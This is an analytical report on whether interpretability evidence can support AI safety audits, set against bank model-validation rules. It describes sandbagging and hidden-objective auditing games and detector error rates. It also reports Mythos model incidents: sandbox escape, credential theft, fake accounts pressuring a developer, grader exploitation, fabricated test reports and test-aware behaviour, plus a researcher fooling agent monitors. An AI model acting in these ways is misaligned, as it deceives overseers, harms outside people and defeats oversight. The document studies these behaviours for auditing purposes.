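The method that scored 0.71 on InterpBench was among the best on GPT-2 Small's name task, with a CMD of 0.03 (lower is better). Another method scored 0.78 on InterpBench but had a CMD of 0.29 on GPT-2. This comparison is only suggestive because the networks differ, but it is a reason to doubt that the circuit that best reproduces a model's behaviour is also the most likely to be correct. None of the 2025 entries has an InterpBench score.

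### An audit of models that underperform on purpose

Researchers can use a built-in circuit to test claims about how a network computes something. To test claims that a property is absent, they use model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have the property. The UK AI Security Institute used them to study sandbagging, in which a model conceals its abilities during an evaluation.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest between two small teams. The red team prepared five models, and the blue team had to work out which were sandbagging. The two sandbagging models were Cedar, which imitated a much weaker model on many tasks unless the prompt contained a password, and Oak, which underperformed only on hacking challenges. The other three did not sandbag, but the red team had designed them to look suspicious. Baobab overused double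 negatives, Maple switched languages in the middle of its reasoning, and Yew was a small model padded with layers that did nothing.

In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes. It classified one of the five models correctly. It flagged all three innocent models and recommended deploying only Cedar.

The blue team based these verdicts mostly on the models' outputs. It also had linear probes, trained to distinguish a model told to play an honest character from one told to play a dishonest character. The probes gave high readings on Cedar across many tasks, more consistently than on any other model. Taylor and colleagues think that using the probes would have led to somewhat better predictions, but the blue team did not trust them enough to rely on them.

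Caution was justified. Double negatives set off the probes in both Baobab and Oak. Maple's readings looked high because the blue team had compared them with a small set of ordinary conversations, and the effect disappeared with a larger set. On Oak, the probes gave no higher readings when the model was sandbagging than when it had the password. The blue team at least caught this last failure, when it told each model to underperform and found that Oak's probe readings did not rise.

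In the second phase, the blue team had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. It fine-tuned a model on a single correct answer and looked for a jump in its score. This exposed Cedar and helped clear Maple, but the team dropped its correct suspicion of Oak, so it classified two of the five models correctly. Later analysis showed that the same fine-tuning would have raised Oak's score on hacking challenges by about 35 percentage points. It also raised the score of the benign model Baobab on a set of science questions by 10 points. Fine-tuning on a correct answer was the most effective detection method in the study. It requires access to the weights, although the evidence it produces is behavioural.

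The blue team flagged all three innocent models, which is consistent, at 95 percent confidence, with a false-positive rate anywhere from 29 to 100 percent. Taylor and colleagues say they cannot estimate error rates from so few models and one blue team. The rate would also depend on which models were tested, because in a practice game without the distracting habits, the blue team flagged none of the innocent ones.

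### Audits of models with hidden behaviours

Marks and colleagues ran a similar game earlier in 2025. Their model had a hidden objective of exploiting flaws in the system that scored its answers, and three of four teams found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Seth and Sankarapu use the game to argue for internal evidence because the teams with interpretability tools did better than the team without them. But they also say that team was denied access to data, so the game cannot show whether the tools or the data made the difference. It also gives no false-positive rate, because it included no models without a hidden objective.

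Human teams cannot repeat an audit once they know the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI agent instead. They made 56 models by planting 14 behaviours, including flattery and a secret preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, in versions of Llama 3.3 70B. They trained some models on example conversations showing the behaviour and others on documents describing it, then trained all of them not to disclose it. The agent audited each model 16 times with each set of tools and ended every audit with ten guesses about the planted behaviour. An audit counted as a success if any guess was right.

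The agent succeeded 35.5 percent of the time with ordinary chat. The best tool raised this to 58.0 percent by having another model write many openings for the target to continue as plain text, outside the usual chat format. This tool and the next two best, at 53.2 and 51.6 percent, used only the target's outputs, not its inner workings.

The value of internal tools depended on how Sheshadri and colleagues had trained the model. The table gives the average change in the agent's success rate when it had one of five internal tools as well as chat.

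| How the model learned the behaviour | How it learned not to confess | Change in success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Copying evasive answers | +6.7 points |
| Conversations | Copying evasive answers | +0.9 points |
| Documents | Learning from both evasive answers and confessions | −3.5 points |
| Conversations | Learning from both evasive answers and confessions | −3.8 points |

Extra evidence can reduce success if it misleads the investigator. One internal tool, honesty steering, adds a direction to the model's activations that should make the model more truthful. Steered models often reported faults they did not have. The agent wasted effort on these false leads, and its success rate fell to 22.3 percent. In other cases, a tool produced the right clue but the agent did not understand it.

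All 56 models had a planted behaviour, so these figures don't measure how often the agent would report one in a model that had none. Because the agent must always make ten guesses, it would presumably make ten about such a model too. A regulator would need a version of the test that allowed the answer "nothing found" and included models for which that answer was correct.

### When asking the model is enough

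A tool that examines a model's inner workings may seem useful only because nobody asked the model the right question. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Pando* with 720 small models that made yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car. Each model was given ten facts but used only one to four of them. They trained a third of the models to explain their rule truthfully, a third to give a false explanation and a third to give none. An AI agent saw ten of a model's decisions, sometimes with the output of one tool, and had to predict the rest.

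When the models explained themselves truthfully, asking them worked at least as well as any internal method. When they gave false explanations or none, methods that estimate how strongly each fact affects the decision improved accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. Neither circuit tracing nor the logit lens, which translates intermediate activations into words, gave a reliable benefit. Zhong and colleagues found that such readouts mostly reflected which facts were in the prompt rather than which ones decided the answer.

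They also proved a limit on what any internal tool can add:

0 ≤ *A*(with tool) − *A*(without tool) ≤ √(*I*/2),

where *A* is the best accuracy anyone could achieve with the available evidence. *I* is how much the tool reveals about the model's decision beyond what the investigator already has, measured in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). If a tool adds 0.02 nats, it can improve accuracy by at most 10 percentage points. If the outputs and explanations already reveal everything the tool does, *I* is zero and the tool cannot help. A developer who files an internal finding should therefore report how well an investigator does with outputs alone.

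Results on medical models are mixed too. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) audited 163 models with planted biases, such as favouring a diagnosis of rheumatoid arthritis for women. For racial bias, all three internal tools improved on output-only auditing. For age bias, honesty steering lowered the agent's average score by 0.21 on a five-point scale. Output-only auditing worked best on models that mentioned the bias in their written reasoning, which suggests that internal tools help most when the reasoning omits the bias.

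### Sparse autoencoders against simpler tools

A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few "features" from a very large set. Researchers then label the features by looking at the text that activates them. Unlike a probe, a sparse autoencoder doesn't need examples of a particular property, so it could in principle reveal a problem nobody thought to look for.

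Sparse autoencoders have done poorly at measuring known properties. Seth and Sankarapu cite several studies in which the autoencoders performed worse than linear probes on practical tasks, and one in which they performed worse than random baselines. On the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), researchers can swap either sparse autoencoder features or the ordinary coordinates of the activations. The features had lower average interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) in all 12 comparisons, by 1 to 12 percentage points. At each method's best layer, the features were ahead in three comparisons, by one point each time.

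Sparse autoencoders have been little better in audits. Zhong and colleagues found no reliable benefit, and Sheshadri and colleagues found little on any type of model. But the method has sometimes helped. One model in AuditBench had a hidden tendency to be sceptical of AI regulation, and the agent found this in only 1 of 16 audits with ordinary chat. With a sparse autoencoder it succeeded in 8, because features about AI governance led it to ask about policy. With each of two tools that used only the model's outputs, it succeeded in 15. In the game that Marks and colleagues ran, teams also found the hidden objective by inspecting active features. The method seems more useful for suggesting what to test than for showing that a model has passed.

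### Planted and naturally occurring properties

Regulators care about faults that arise in ordinary training, but planted faults may be easier to find. Researchers usually plant a property by further training a finished model on a narrow set of examples. This can leave traces in the activations that a tool can detect even when the prompt is unrelated to the property.

In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested how much the training method affects how easily internal tools can read a model. They gave small models harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, using seven methods, and adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk displayed it about equally often. In the most realistic method, they worked the quirk into the data the model's developer had originally used for a late stage of training. The resulting models were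 often harder to read with internal tools than models trained in the usual way. Models that had picked up the quirk by learning from another model's answers were even harder to read.

Error rates measured on standard model organisms are therefore probably too low. Correcting for this would be difficult because, apart from these two patterns, the ranking of training methods changed with the quirk, the tool and the base model.

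Planting a property in a model can also make the property harder to find. Wang and colleagues showed that planting often damages the model. In 80 of Zhong and colleagues' models, general chat quality was 86 percent of the original model's, and a measure of how natural their written reasoning looked was only 47 percent. Wang and colleagues retrained the models with a gentler method. The logit lens improved most on the models whose general abilities recovered most, so its poor results in the original study may be partly due to this damage. However, the evidence is correlational and mixed. Among the models with gender bias, a related tool detected less of the bias in those with better chat quality.

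Taylor and colleagues make a similar point about sandbagging. Their red team trained models directly to underperform, so the models never had to reason about it in writing, where an auditor could have seen it. A model that developed the strategy by itself might reveal it, or it might adapt to the auditor's methods. Training may also restore a password-protected ability more easily than one that a model withholds through a strategy it developed itself.

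### What a 1 percent false-positive rate means

Probes for deceptive answers have the best error rates. Seth and Sankarapu report an experiment in which linear probes caught 95 to 99 percent of strategically deceptive responses, with a false-positive rate of 1 percent. The AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen deceptive response scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one, was between 0.96 and 0.999. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

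A test with a high AUROC can still miss many deceptive responses. If the readings for honest and deceptive responses follow bell curves of the same width, a test with an AUROC of 0.96 catches about 56 percent of deceptive responses at a 1 percent false-positive rate. Catching 95 percent would require an AUROC of about 0.998. An auditor should therefore ask for the catch rate at a stated false-positive rate.

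Even then, what a positive result means depends on how common the property is. Suppose one model in a hundred has a hidden objective, and a detector catches 95 percent of those models and wrongly flags 1 percent of the others. Among 10,000 models, the results would be as follows.

| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden objective | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| No hidden objective | 99 | 9,801 | 9,900 |
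| Total | 194 | 9,806 | 10,000 |

Only 95 of the 194 flagged models, or 49 percent, have a hidden objective. If one model in a thousand had a hidden objective, the figure would be about 9 percent. A flag is therefore a good reason to investigate a model further but a poor reason to ban it. If a second detector with the same error rates also flagged a model, the 49 percent would rise to about 99 percent, provided the two detectors' mistakes were independent. They may well not be, since a habit like overusing double negatives could make both detectors flag a model wrongly.

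A clean result lowers the risk of a hidden objective from 1 percent to about 0.05 percent, because only 5 of the 9,806 cleared models have one. But if the 95 percent detection rate comes from planted objectives, and the detector catches only half of those that arise naturally, then 50 of 9,851 cleared models have one. In that case, a clean result only halves the risk, to about 0.5 percent.

The example also assumes that the error rates apply to whole models, whereas the published probe figures are for single responses. If an auditor tests 1,000 responses from an honest model, a 1 percent false-positive rate produces about 10 false alarms. An auditor who rejected every model with even one alarm would therefore reject almost every honest model. An auditor who rejected only models with more than 20 alarms would reject fewer than one honest model in 500, if the errors are independent. But a model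 that deceived in 10 of the 1,000 responses would produce about 19 alarms on average and would pass roughly six times in ten.

An auditor would need many models to establish a detector's error rates on whole models. The auditor could conclude with 95 percent confidence that the detector misses fewer than 5 percent of faulty models if it caught 59 out of 59. Concluding with the same confidence that it flags fewer than 1 percent of sound models would require testing it on about 300 of them without a false alarm. Taylor and colleagues had four sandbagging models and six that were not sandbagging across their two games.

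## Internal evidence in actual safety assessments

Some developers already use internal evidence to assess commercial models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes a system card with each major release, describing the tests it ran beforehand. Its cards for Claude Mythos Preview, Mythos 5, Mythos 5.1 and Mythos 5.2, released between April and November 2026, all include a section on the model's internals. The last three models also have a version called Claude Fable, with the same weights but stricter safeguards.

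These assessments show that researchers can examine a frontier model's internals on a commercial schedule, and that the findings can be relevant to claims regulators care about. Researchers can check an auditor's answer when they have planted the behaviour themselves, but nobody knows the right answer for Mythos, so the assessments do not measure how often the findings are wrong.

### Signs of concealment in Mythos Preview

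Early versions of Mythos Preview sometimes broke rules to complete a task. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* describes how the model escaped a restricted environment and then posted about its success on public websites. Using interpretability tools, Anthropic found active features related to concealment, strategic manipulation and avoiding suspicion. *Overview*, an independent summary of the system card, links these features to several kinds of misconduct, including stealing credentials.

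The misconduct was already visible in the model's actions. The features added evidence that the model was hiding what it did rather than simply blundering. That evidence is useful but fairly weak, because a "concealment" feature might also activate when a model is only reading about concealment.

Anthropic also found that the model privately considered whether it was being tested in about 29 percent of transcripts from the main behavioural tests, according to the wiki page *claude mythos preview*. Anthropic restricted the model's release, but *Overview* attributes that decision to the model's hacking abilities, so the company would presumably have done the same without the internal findings.

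### Suppressing grader awareness in Mythos 5

Anthropic reported in its June 2026 system card for Mythos 5 that the model still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. Anthropic's internal analyses indicated that the model was aware at the time that these actions were transgressive.

The company also measured grader awareness, meaning internal signs that the model is treating a task as something that will be scored. According to a blog summary by Digital Applied (2026), about 24 percent of training episodes showed hidden grader awareness in coding environments where the model had the most opportunity to cheat the grader. In 6 percent, the model was exploiting it. Grader awareness increased during training but was lower in ordinary use.

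Researchers then steered the model against grader awareness by altering its activations. This changed how the model communicated in coding tasks. Digital Applied reports that grader awareness affected how the model presented its work, such as how much it hedged, but not the code itself.

An experiment like this is more useful to an auditor than a count of active features, because it tests whether the model's awareness of being tested affects its behaviour. Suppose a model takes forbidden shortcuts in 2 percent of tests, and in 6 percent after researchers suppress that awareness. The higher figure might be a better guide to its behaviour in real use. But the auditor would also need the result of suppressing a random direction by the same amount. If that also raised the rate to 6 percent, the extra shortcuts could be due to damage to the model.

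### Turning activations into sentences

For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic used a tool that describes activations in ordinary language. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works. One language model writes a description of an activation, and a second tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, so the description has to carry information about the activation. Training does not directly reward readable or faithful descriptions, but the researchers found that the descriptions became more informative as training went on.

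Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 presents the tool as a way to study the model's intentions without trusting its written reasoning. One test gives good reason not to rely on that reasoning alone. Researchers told the model to complete a harmful side task without alerting an AI monitor that could read everything it wrote. The model succeeded in about 13 percent of attempts, and in about 22 percent when the researchers switched off its extended reasoning.

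The analysis began with transcripts that Anthropic's behavioural monitoring had flagged as concerning. An investigator built on Claude compared the descriptions of the activations with what the model had written. Claude then grouped the discrepancies into patterns, which human staff reviewed. Anthropic published ten patterns, such as leaving out a caveat that the model internally treated as important, or acting as if the user had approved something when they had not.

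In one example, the model was rewriting the computer opponent in a browser game. It reported that one version "wins decisively" in its test runs, but it had no tools for running code. The descriptions indicated that the model was "inventing a narrative of having run the experiment". An auditor could have spotted the false report from the transcript. The internal evidence bears on whether the model registered the report as false, which would make the report more like a lie than a mistake.

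Even that claim is uncertain. The conversation contained no test run, so the activations may have carried this information whether or not the model used it when writing the report. Zhong and colleagues found a similar problem with internal readouts of their small models.

The second example is harder to explain from the transcript. Over many simulated months, the model talked to a user who had become dependent on it and repeatedly directed them towards friends and a therapist. Nobody in the conversation had mentioned evaluation, but the descriptions called the conversation a "reward-model scoring example". An auditor who saw only the outputs would have counted the model's behavior as evidence of good character. If the description is right, that evidence is weaker, because the model may have behaved well because it expected to be graded.

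Anthropic concluded that the ten patterns were consistent with earlier models and did not indicate significant misalignment. The published analysis does not report how often any of them occurred, and it could not have given representative frequencies because most of the transcripts had already been flagged. All the activations came from an early snapshot of the model, so an auditor would also need evidence that the findings still applied to the released version.

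### A score that rose to 43 percent

Anthropic did publish a frequency for Mythos 5.2. An AI investigator used interpretability tools to examine each transcript from the main behavioural audit, and an AI judge scored it from 1 to 10 (cheema, 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*). A score of 6 or more meant that the internal readings connected the model's awareness of being tested to a concrete choice it made.

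| Model | Transcripts scoring 6 or more |
|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 32% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

The 29 percent for Mythos Preview counts transcripts in which the model only considered that it might be in a test, so it does not belong in this series.

cheema objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behaviour, in either direction or size. The direction is important. A model that behaves better when it suspects a test will look safer than it is. But one of the patterns in Mythos 5.1 was that the model recognised a test of whether it would refuse a request, decided the situation was fake, and complied anyway. Such a model could look more dangerous than it is. The 43 percent could include both kinds of case.

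An outside researcher, peralice, found evidence of a large effect using outputs alone. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice gave models a task that invited cheating, with or without an opening line saying that the environment measured agents' behaviour. The line reduced Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34 to 7 percent, but Fable 5.1's only from 57 to 53 percent. peralice calls the work very tentative, and it covers a single environment. It also shows only how a model responds when told about a test. Measuring how often a model suspects a test without being told requires something like Anthropic's score.

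Despite the higher score, Anthropic kept its overall rating of the risk from misalignment at "low" for Mythos 5.2. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz tentatively agrees with that rating in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

### The evidence that changed the risk rating

Anthropic had raised that rating, its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, from "very low" to "low" a few months earlier, in August 2026. It attributed the change to recent disclosures about its models' behaviour in cybersecurity evaluations.

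The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had reported one such case on 4 August. It had asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access on and the usual cyber safeguards off. Anthropic acknowledges in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) that in 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the test's scope that affected real people and organisations. In one case, it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

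Anthropic and AISI both investigated further and found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they tested. XenoSpectrum reports that the two organisations disagree about why newer models behaved better. Training may have improved them, or they may have become better at recognising an evaluation. The test outputs fit either explanation. Internal evidence could help if researchers suppressed test awareness in a newer model and reran the scenario. The case for better training would be stronger if the model still behaved well and the suppression had clearly worked.

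Internal evidence also has a limited place in the overall safety argument. In its August *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic gives four grounds for thinking that severe, pervasive and undetected misalignment is very unlikely: its experience with earlier models, its experience with training processes designed to produce misalignment, the way it trained the current models, and its alignment assessment. The internal analyses are one part of that assessment. The report lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes.

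Internal findings do not appear to have changed the release of any of the four Mythos models. Anthropic has mostly used them to interpret behaviour that other tests had already revealed, and to judge how far to trust those tests. This is still useful, and is close to how accountants use corroborating evidence.

### Levels of access

All these internal findings come from the developer, and an outsider needs access to the model to check them. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) describes the main levels of access.

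| Access | What the auditor can examine |
|---|---|
| Black-box | Outputs for inputs the auditor chooses |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as selected activations |
| White-box | All weights and activations, with the ability to alter or retrain the model |
| Outside-the-box | Documents, training data, code, internal test results and answers from staff |

Casper and colleagues argued that black-box tests can miss faults and reveal little about their causes. With white-box access, an auditor can use the model's gradients to search for inputs that cause failures, examine its activations, and fine-tune it to bring out hidden abilities. AISI's later sandbagging games support this use of fine-tuning. Developers worry that white-box access could leak their weights, but Casper and colleagues pointed out that an auditor can run these tests on the developer's own servers without receiving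 a copy of the model.

Outside access has grown since then, mostly by voluntary agreement. Seth and Sankarapu list AISI, METR, Apollo Research and FAR.AI as organisations that have expanded their pre-deployment work with frontier laboratories. They say joint work by Apollo and OpenAI showed that better access helps testers draw out a model's behaviour. But in their view, independent evaluators still lack the weights, activations and held-out probe data needed to repeat the most promising internal tests.

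Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have released their training code and trained autoencoders for popular open models, so outsiders can test the method but not the findings about Claude.

### What METR could see

METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk assessments. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), it saw both redacted and unredacted drafts. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 4.6, gives the most detailed account of its access.

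For that review, Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR also used public sources and its own tests of the model. It had a lot of outside-the-box access, but it does not list weights or activations among the materials it received, so it apparently had no white-box access.

Anthropic attributed four of the five redactions in the public version of the report to intellectual property and one to public safety. METR thought publishing the passages would have disadvantaged Anthropic somewhat without telling the public much more about the risk, although it thought some information from one passage could have been released with little harm to Anthropic. The redacted material had little influence on METR's conclusions. Anthropic could veto METR's review, and METR reworded one minor point to reveal less about the model's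 training.

The correspondence mattered more than the redactions. Anthropic told METR privately that a test of the model's ability to complete harmful tasks unnoticed had methodological problems and had probably overstated that ability. This information, which readers of the published score did not have, made METR slightly less worried about the ability itself but slightly more inclined to expect undetected errors in Anthropic's other experiments.

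METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6's misaligned actions was very low but not negligible. It would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. It gave different verdicts on two claims that are easy to confuse:

- Anthropic's assessment, which included interpretability work, had found no evidence of dangerous, coherent misaligned goals. METR agreed.
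- The model was very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the assessment. METR was uncertain.

The first claim gives an auditor little reassurance without the second. METR doubted that the assessment was sensitive enough, partly because models can recognise artificial scenarios and other testing had revealed misbehaviour that the assessment missed. It asked for a deeper study of evaluation awareness. Two months later, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reported that their autoencoders had detected unspoken evaluation awareness in Opus 4.6 during Anthropic's pre-release audit. Access to such internal findings could have informed the outside reviewer's main objection.

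METR also complained that Anthropic never specified what kind or frequency of misaligned behaviour would count as evidence of dangerous goals. The same problem affects the ten patterns in Mythos 5.1. Without a criterion set in advance, a developer can describe almost any pattern as consistent with earlier models and not a significant concern.

Access has varied between reviews. According to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026), one of its researchers spent weeks inside Anthropic, with access to internal systems, testing the software that monitors the company's AI agents. The researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort, though the monitors would almost certainly have caught a model that had to write down the same plans. The researcher's access was unusually deep, but it was to the monitoring rather than the model's activations.

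The later *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes of METR, relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the August report. Anthropic again had a veto and the right to redact, but redacted nothing. The reviewers expect different terms in future, because Anthropic has since announced a new policy on access for independent evaluators.

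### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Laboratories disagree about which internal methods are worth pursuing. Seth and Sankarapu describe a shift at Google DeepMind from "ambitious reverse-engineering toward pragmatic interpretability" and treat Anthropic as the main exception to a wider retreat. In March 2025, DeepMind's interpretability team said it would give sparse autoencoders lower priority after they performed worse than linear probes at detecting harmful intent in prompts. The team later argued that researchers should start with simple methods and measure progress on tasks with checkable results.

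Anthropic has continued to build tools for open-ended investigation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues present their autoencoders as "a convenient interface for interpretability", which lets an investigator read a model's internal state without first deciding what to look for. A probe requires that decision, but researchers can measure its error rate on new examples. There is no obvious way to do so for a description such as "inventing a narrative".

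The two positions are closer than they may seem. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested their method on a task with a known answer, an automated audit of a deliberately misaligned model, where AI agents equipped with the autoencoders outperformed the baselines. They also used other methods to corroborate their findings on Opus 4.6. An auditor could reasonably use both approaches, looking for what might be wrong with open-ended tools and then testing for it with a probe or an intervention that has known error rates.

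Neither approach requires a complete account of the algorithm a model runs. None of the findings on the four Mythos models described above is a circuit faithfulness score or an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). A regulator that set a minimum IIA would therefore be asking for a different kind of evidence than Anthropic has been publishing.

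## How bank regulators accept a model

A bank that trades shares and bonds can use its own statistical model to calculate how much capital to hold against losses, but only if its supervisor accepts the model. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, has had a numerical test for these models since its *Supervisory Framework for the Use of "Backtesting"* (1996). American regulators are less strict about the many other models banks use, and leave the standard of evidence largely to the bank.

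### Validation under the American guidance

The main American document is the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, or SR 26-2, which the Federal Reserve issued in April 2026 with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. It replaced SR 11-7, which had guided American banks since 2011. It covers complex statistical, economic and financial models, including credit scores and loss forecasts, and is meant mainly for banks with over $30 billion in assets.

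The guidance divides validation into three parts, as SR 11-7 did. One is conceptual soundness, which means that the model's design, assumptions and data suit its purpose. If a bank builds a neural network to predict which mortgages will default, a validator might check whether the loans in the training data resemble the ones the bank now makes, and whether the predicted risk rises with the borrower's debts.

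Validators can check an option-pricing formula against financial theory, but they have little theory to check a neural network against. The guidance acknowledges this problem and suggests that "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models" may be more practical for some models. This is the clearest basis for using internal evidence in American bank supervision. But the guidance does not define an interpretability measure or set a minimum score, so a bank could offer an ablation study or just a chart of the inputs that most affect the output.

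Outcomes analysis compares the model's outputs with what happened. If the network gives each of 10,000 mortgages a 2 percent chance of default, the bank should expect about 200 defaults. If the defaults are independent, the number will usually fall between 172 and 228, so 260 would be strong evidence against the model. In a recession many borrowers default together, so the validator would have to allow a wider margin.

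The third part, ongoing monitoring, repeats checks like these as customers, products and markets change. A bank sets its own thresholds for acceptable performance and considers adjusting or rebuilding a model that fails to meet them.

How much a bank needs evidence of conceptual soundness depends partly on how quickly it learns outcomes. It can compare a trading model's predictions with results every day, but a mortgage can take years to default, and the lender never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. The bank therefore has to rely on its mortgage model long before it can use outcomes to correct it. This makes evidence about how the model works more useful for mortgages than for trading, although it is also harder to check.

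The guidance also calls for "effective challenge", which means critical analysis by objective experts who are independent enough to criticise a model and have enough standing to get it changed. This standard is hard for outside reviewers of AI models to meet. METR had the expertise to review Anthropic's risk reports, but Anthropic could veto what METR published.

Banks often buy models from vendors that keep the code and training data secret. Under the guidance, the bank should still understand the vendor's design and development data, and compare the model's outputs with outcomes. A bank without access to the weights could make that comparison much more easily than it could understand the design and data.

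The guidance is not enforceable. It states that supervisors will not criticise a bank for failing to follow it, although they may still act if poor management of model risk leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. Calling it guidance may understate its influence. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion piece, notes that the Government Accountability Office found SR 11-7 to be a rule under federal law even though regulators had issued it as guidance.

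### Generative AI and the OCC's examiners

SR 26-2 excludes generative and agentic AI, which it calls "novel and rapidly evolving". It therefore covers a neural network that scores loan applications but not a language model that answers customers. This leaves out most of the models that mechanistic interpretability researchers study. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the guidance, announced that the agencies would ask the public for information about banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI.

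Regulators had no settled method to offer instead. Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026) quotes an OCC report from May that lists "lack of explainability" and "validation challenges where industry approaches are evolving" among the problems with advanced AI.

In November 2026, the OCC issued a framework for examiners of national banks. It calls AI "super intelligence", following a recent executive order, and applies mainly to generative and agentic systems. Its central principle is that controls could become stricter as the consequences of failure grow, however sophisticated the technology is. For example, a simple rule-based agent that can start payments could be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

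Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) reports that the framework suggests some principles of model risk management "may be instructive" for validation and testing, but a bank can adapt them to systems that change often or give different answers to the same question. The rigour and independence of testing may depend on how important the use is. Monitoring may cover both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm. Explainability is one of several factors in classifying a system's risk.

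The framework creates no new requirements for banks. Its section on assurance covers evidence that the controls around a system still work, such as test results and internal audits. A bank could provide that evidence without explaining how a language model reaches its answers. A developer makes a similar argument when it relies on monitoring to prevent serious harm.

### Counting the days when losses exceed the forecast

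Basel's test for trading models is much more specific. Each day, the model forecasts a loss that the bank should exceed on only one day in a hundred. If the forecast is €10 million and the bank loses €12 million, the day counts as an exception. An accurate model should produce about 2.5 exceptions in 250 days, about a year of trading.

The Basel Committee's *Internal models approach* sorts the results into three zones. The multiplier scales the capital that the model says the bank needs.

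| Zone | Exceptions in 250 days | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Green | 0 to 4 | 1.50 |
| Amber (formerly yellow) | 5 to 9 | 1.70 to 1.92 |
| Red | 10 or more | 2.00 |

A bank with five exceptions therefore needs about 13 percent more capital than one with four. The size of this penalty has a statistical basis. Five exceptions in 250 days suggest that the forecast covers only 98 percent of days. If profits and losses follow a bell curve, raising the forecast by about 13 percent restores coverage to 99 percent. If a model is in the red zone, the supervisor automatically raises the multiplier and may forbid the bank to use the model.

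Banks have a reason to forecast small losses, because smaller forecasts reduce the capital they must hold, and some have understated their forecasts. The test's rules make bad results harder to hide. If the bank cannot calculate a day's profit or forecast, the day counts as an exception. The bank must also calculate each day's profit in two ways. The first is the actual result without fees and commissions, which can hide a trading loss. The second is what the bank would have made if it had kept the previous evening's positions, which excludes trades made during the day because they can produce losses the forecast was never meant to cover. The bank counts exceptions separately for each and reports the larger count.

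A rule like Basel's, which treats missing results as failures, would make a considerable difference in interpretability. Under such a rule, the analyses that Mahale discarded because they produced no acceptable circuit would have counted against the provider.

### How often the test is wrong

The Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* gives the error rates for different cut-offs. In the table below, a model fails if it has at least the stated number of exceptions. "Coverage" is the true share of days on which losses stay within the forecast.

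| Cut-off | Accurate model fails | 98% coverage passes | 97% coverage passes | 95% coverage passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 45.7% | 12.2% | 1.9% | 0.0% |
| 5 | 10.8% | 43.9% | 12.8% | 0.5% |
| 7 | 1.4% | 76.4% | 37.5% | 3.1% |
| 10 | 0.0% | 97.0% | 77.9% | 19.5% |

With a cut-off of five exceptions, an accurate model has about an 11 percent chance of failing. A model with 98 percent coverage, which has exceptions twice as often as it should, has a 44 percent chance of passing. Lowering the cut-off to three would fail most of these models, but also almost half of the accurate ones. The Basel Committee rejected a single threshold for this reason. It advises the supervisor to seek more information about a model in the amber zone before acting.

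The exact number of exceptions also affects how suspicious a supervisor should be. A model with 98 percent coverage is about 2.6 times as likely as an accurate one to produce exactly five exceptions, and about 20 times as likely to produce exactly eight. If a supervisor thought the two equally probable beforehand, then by Bayes' rule they should be about 73 percent confident that the model is the faulty one after five exceptions, and about 95 percent confident after eight.

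More data would reduce both kinds of error. With 1,000 days and a cut-off of 15, an accurate model would fail about 8 percent of the time, and one with 98 percent coverage would pass about 10 percent of the time. But collecting 1,000 days of results takes four years, and the bank may have changed its model by then. Interchange interventions avoid this delay, because a laboratory can run a thousand of them in minutes.

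Basel's error rates also assume that each day's result is independent of the others. In a financial crisis, several exceptions may occur in one week, and many banks may have them at once. The rules allow supervisors to be lenient about these exceptions, but only in extraordinary circumstances that affect the whole system.

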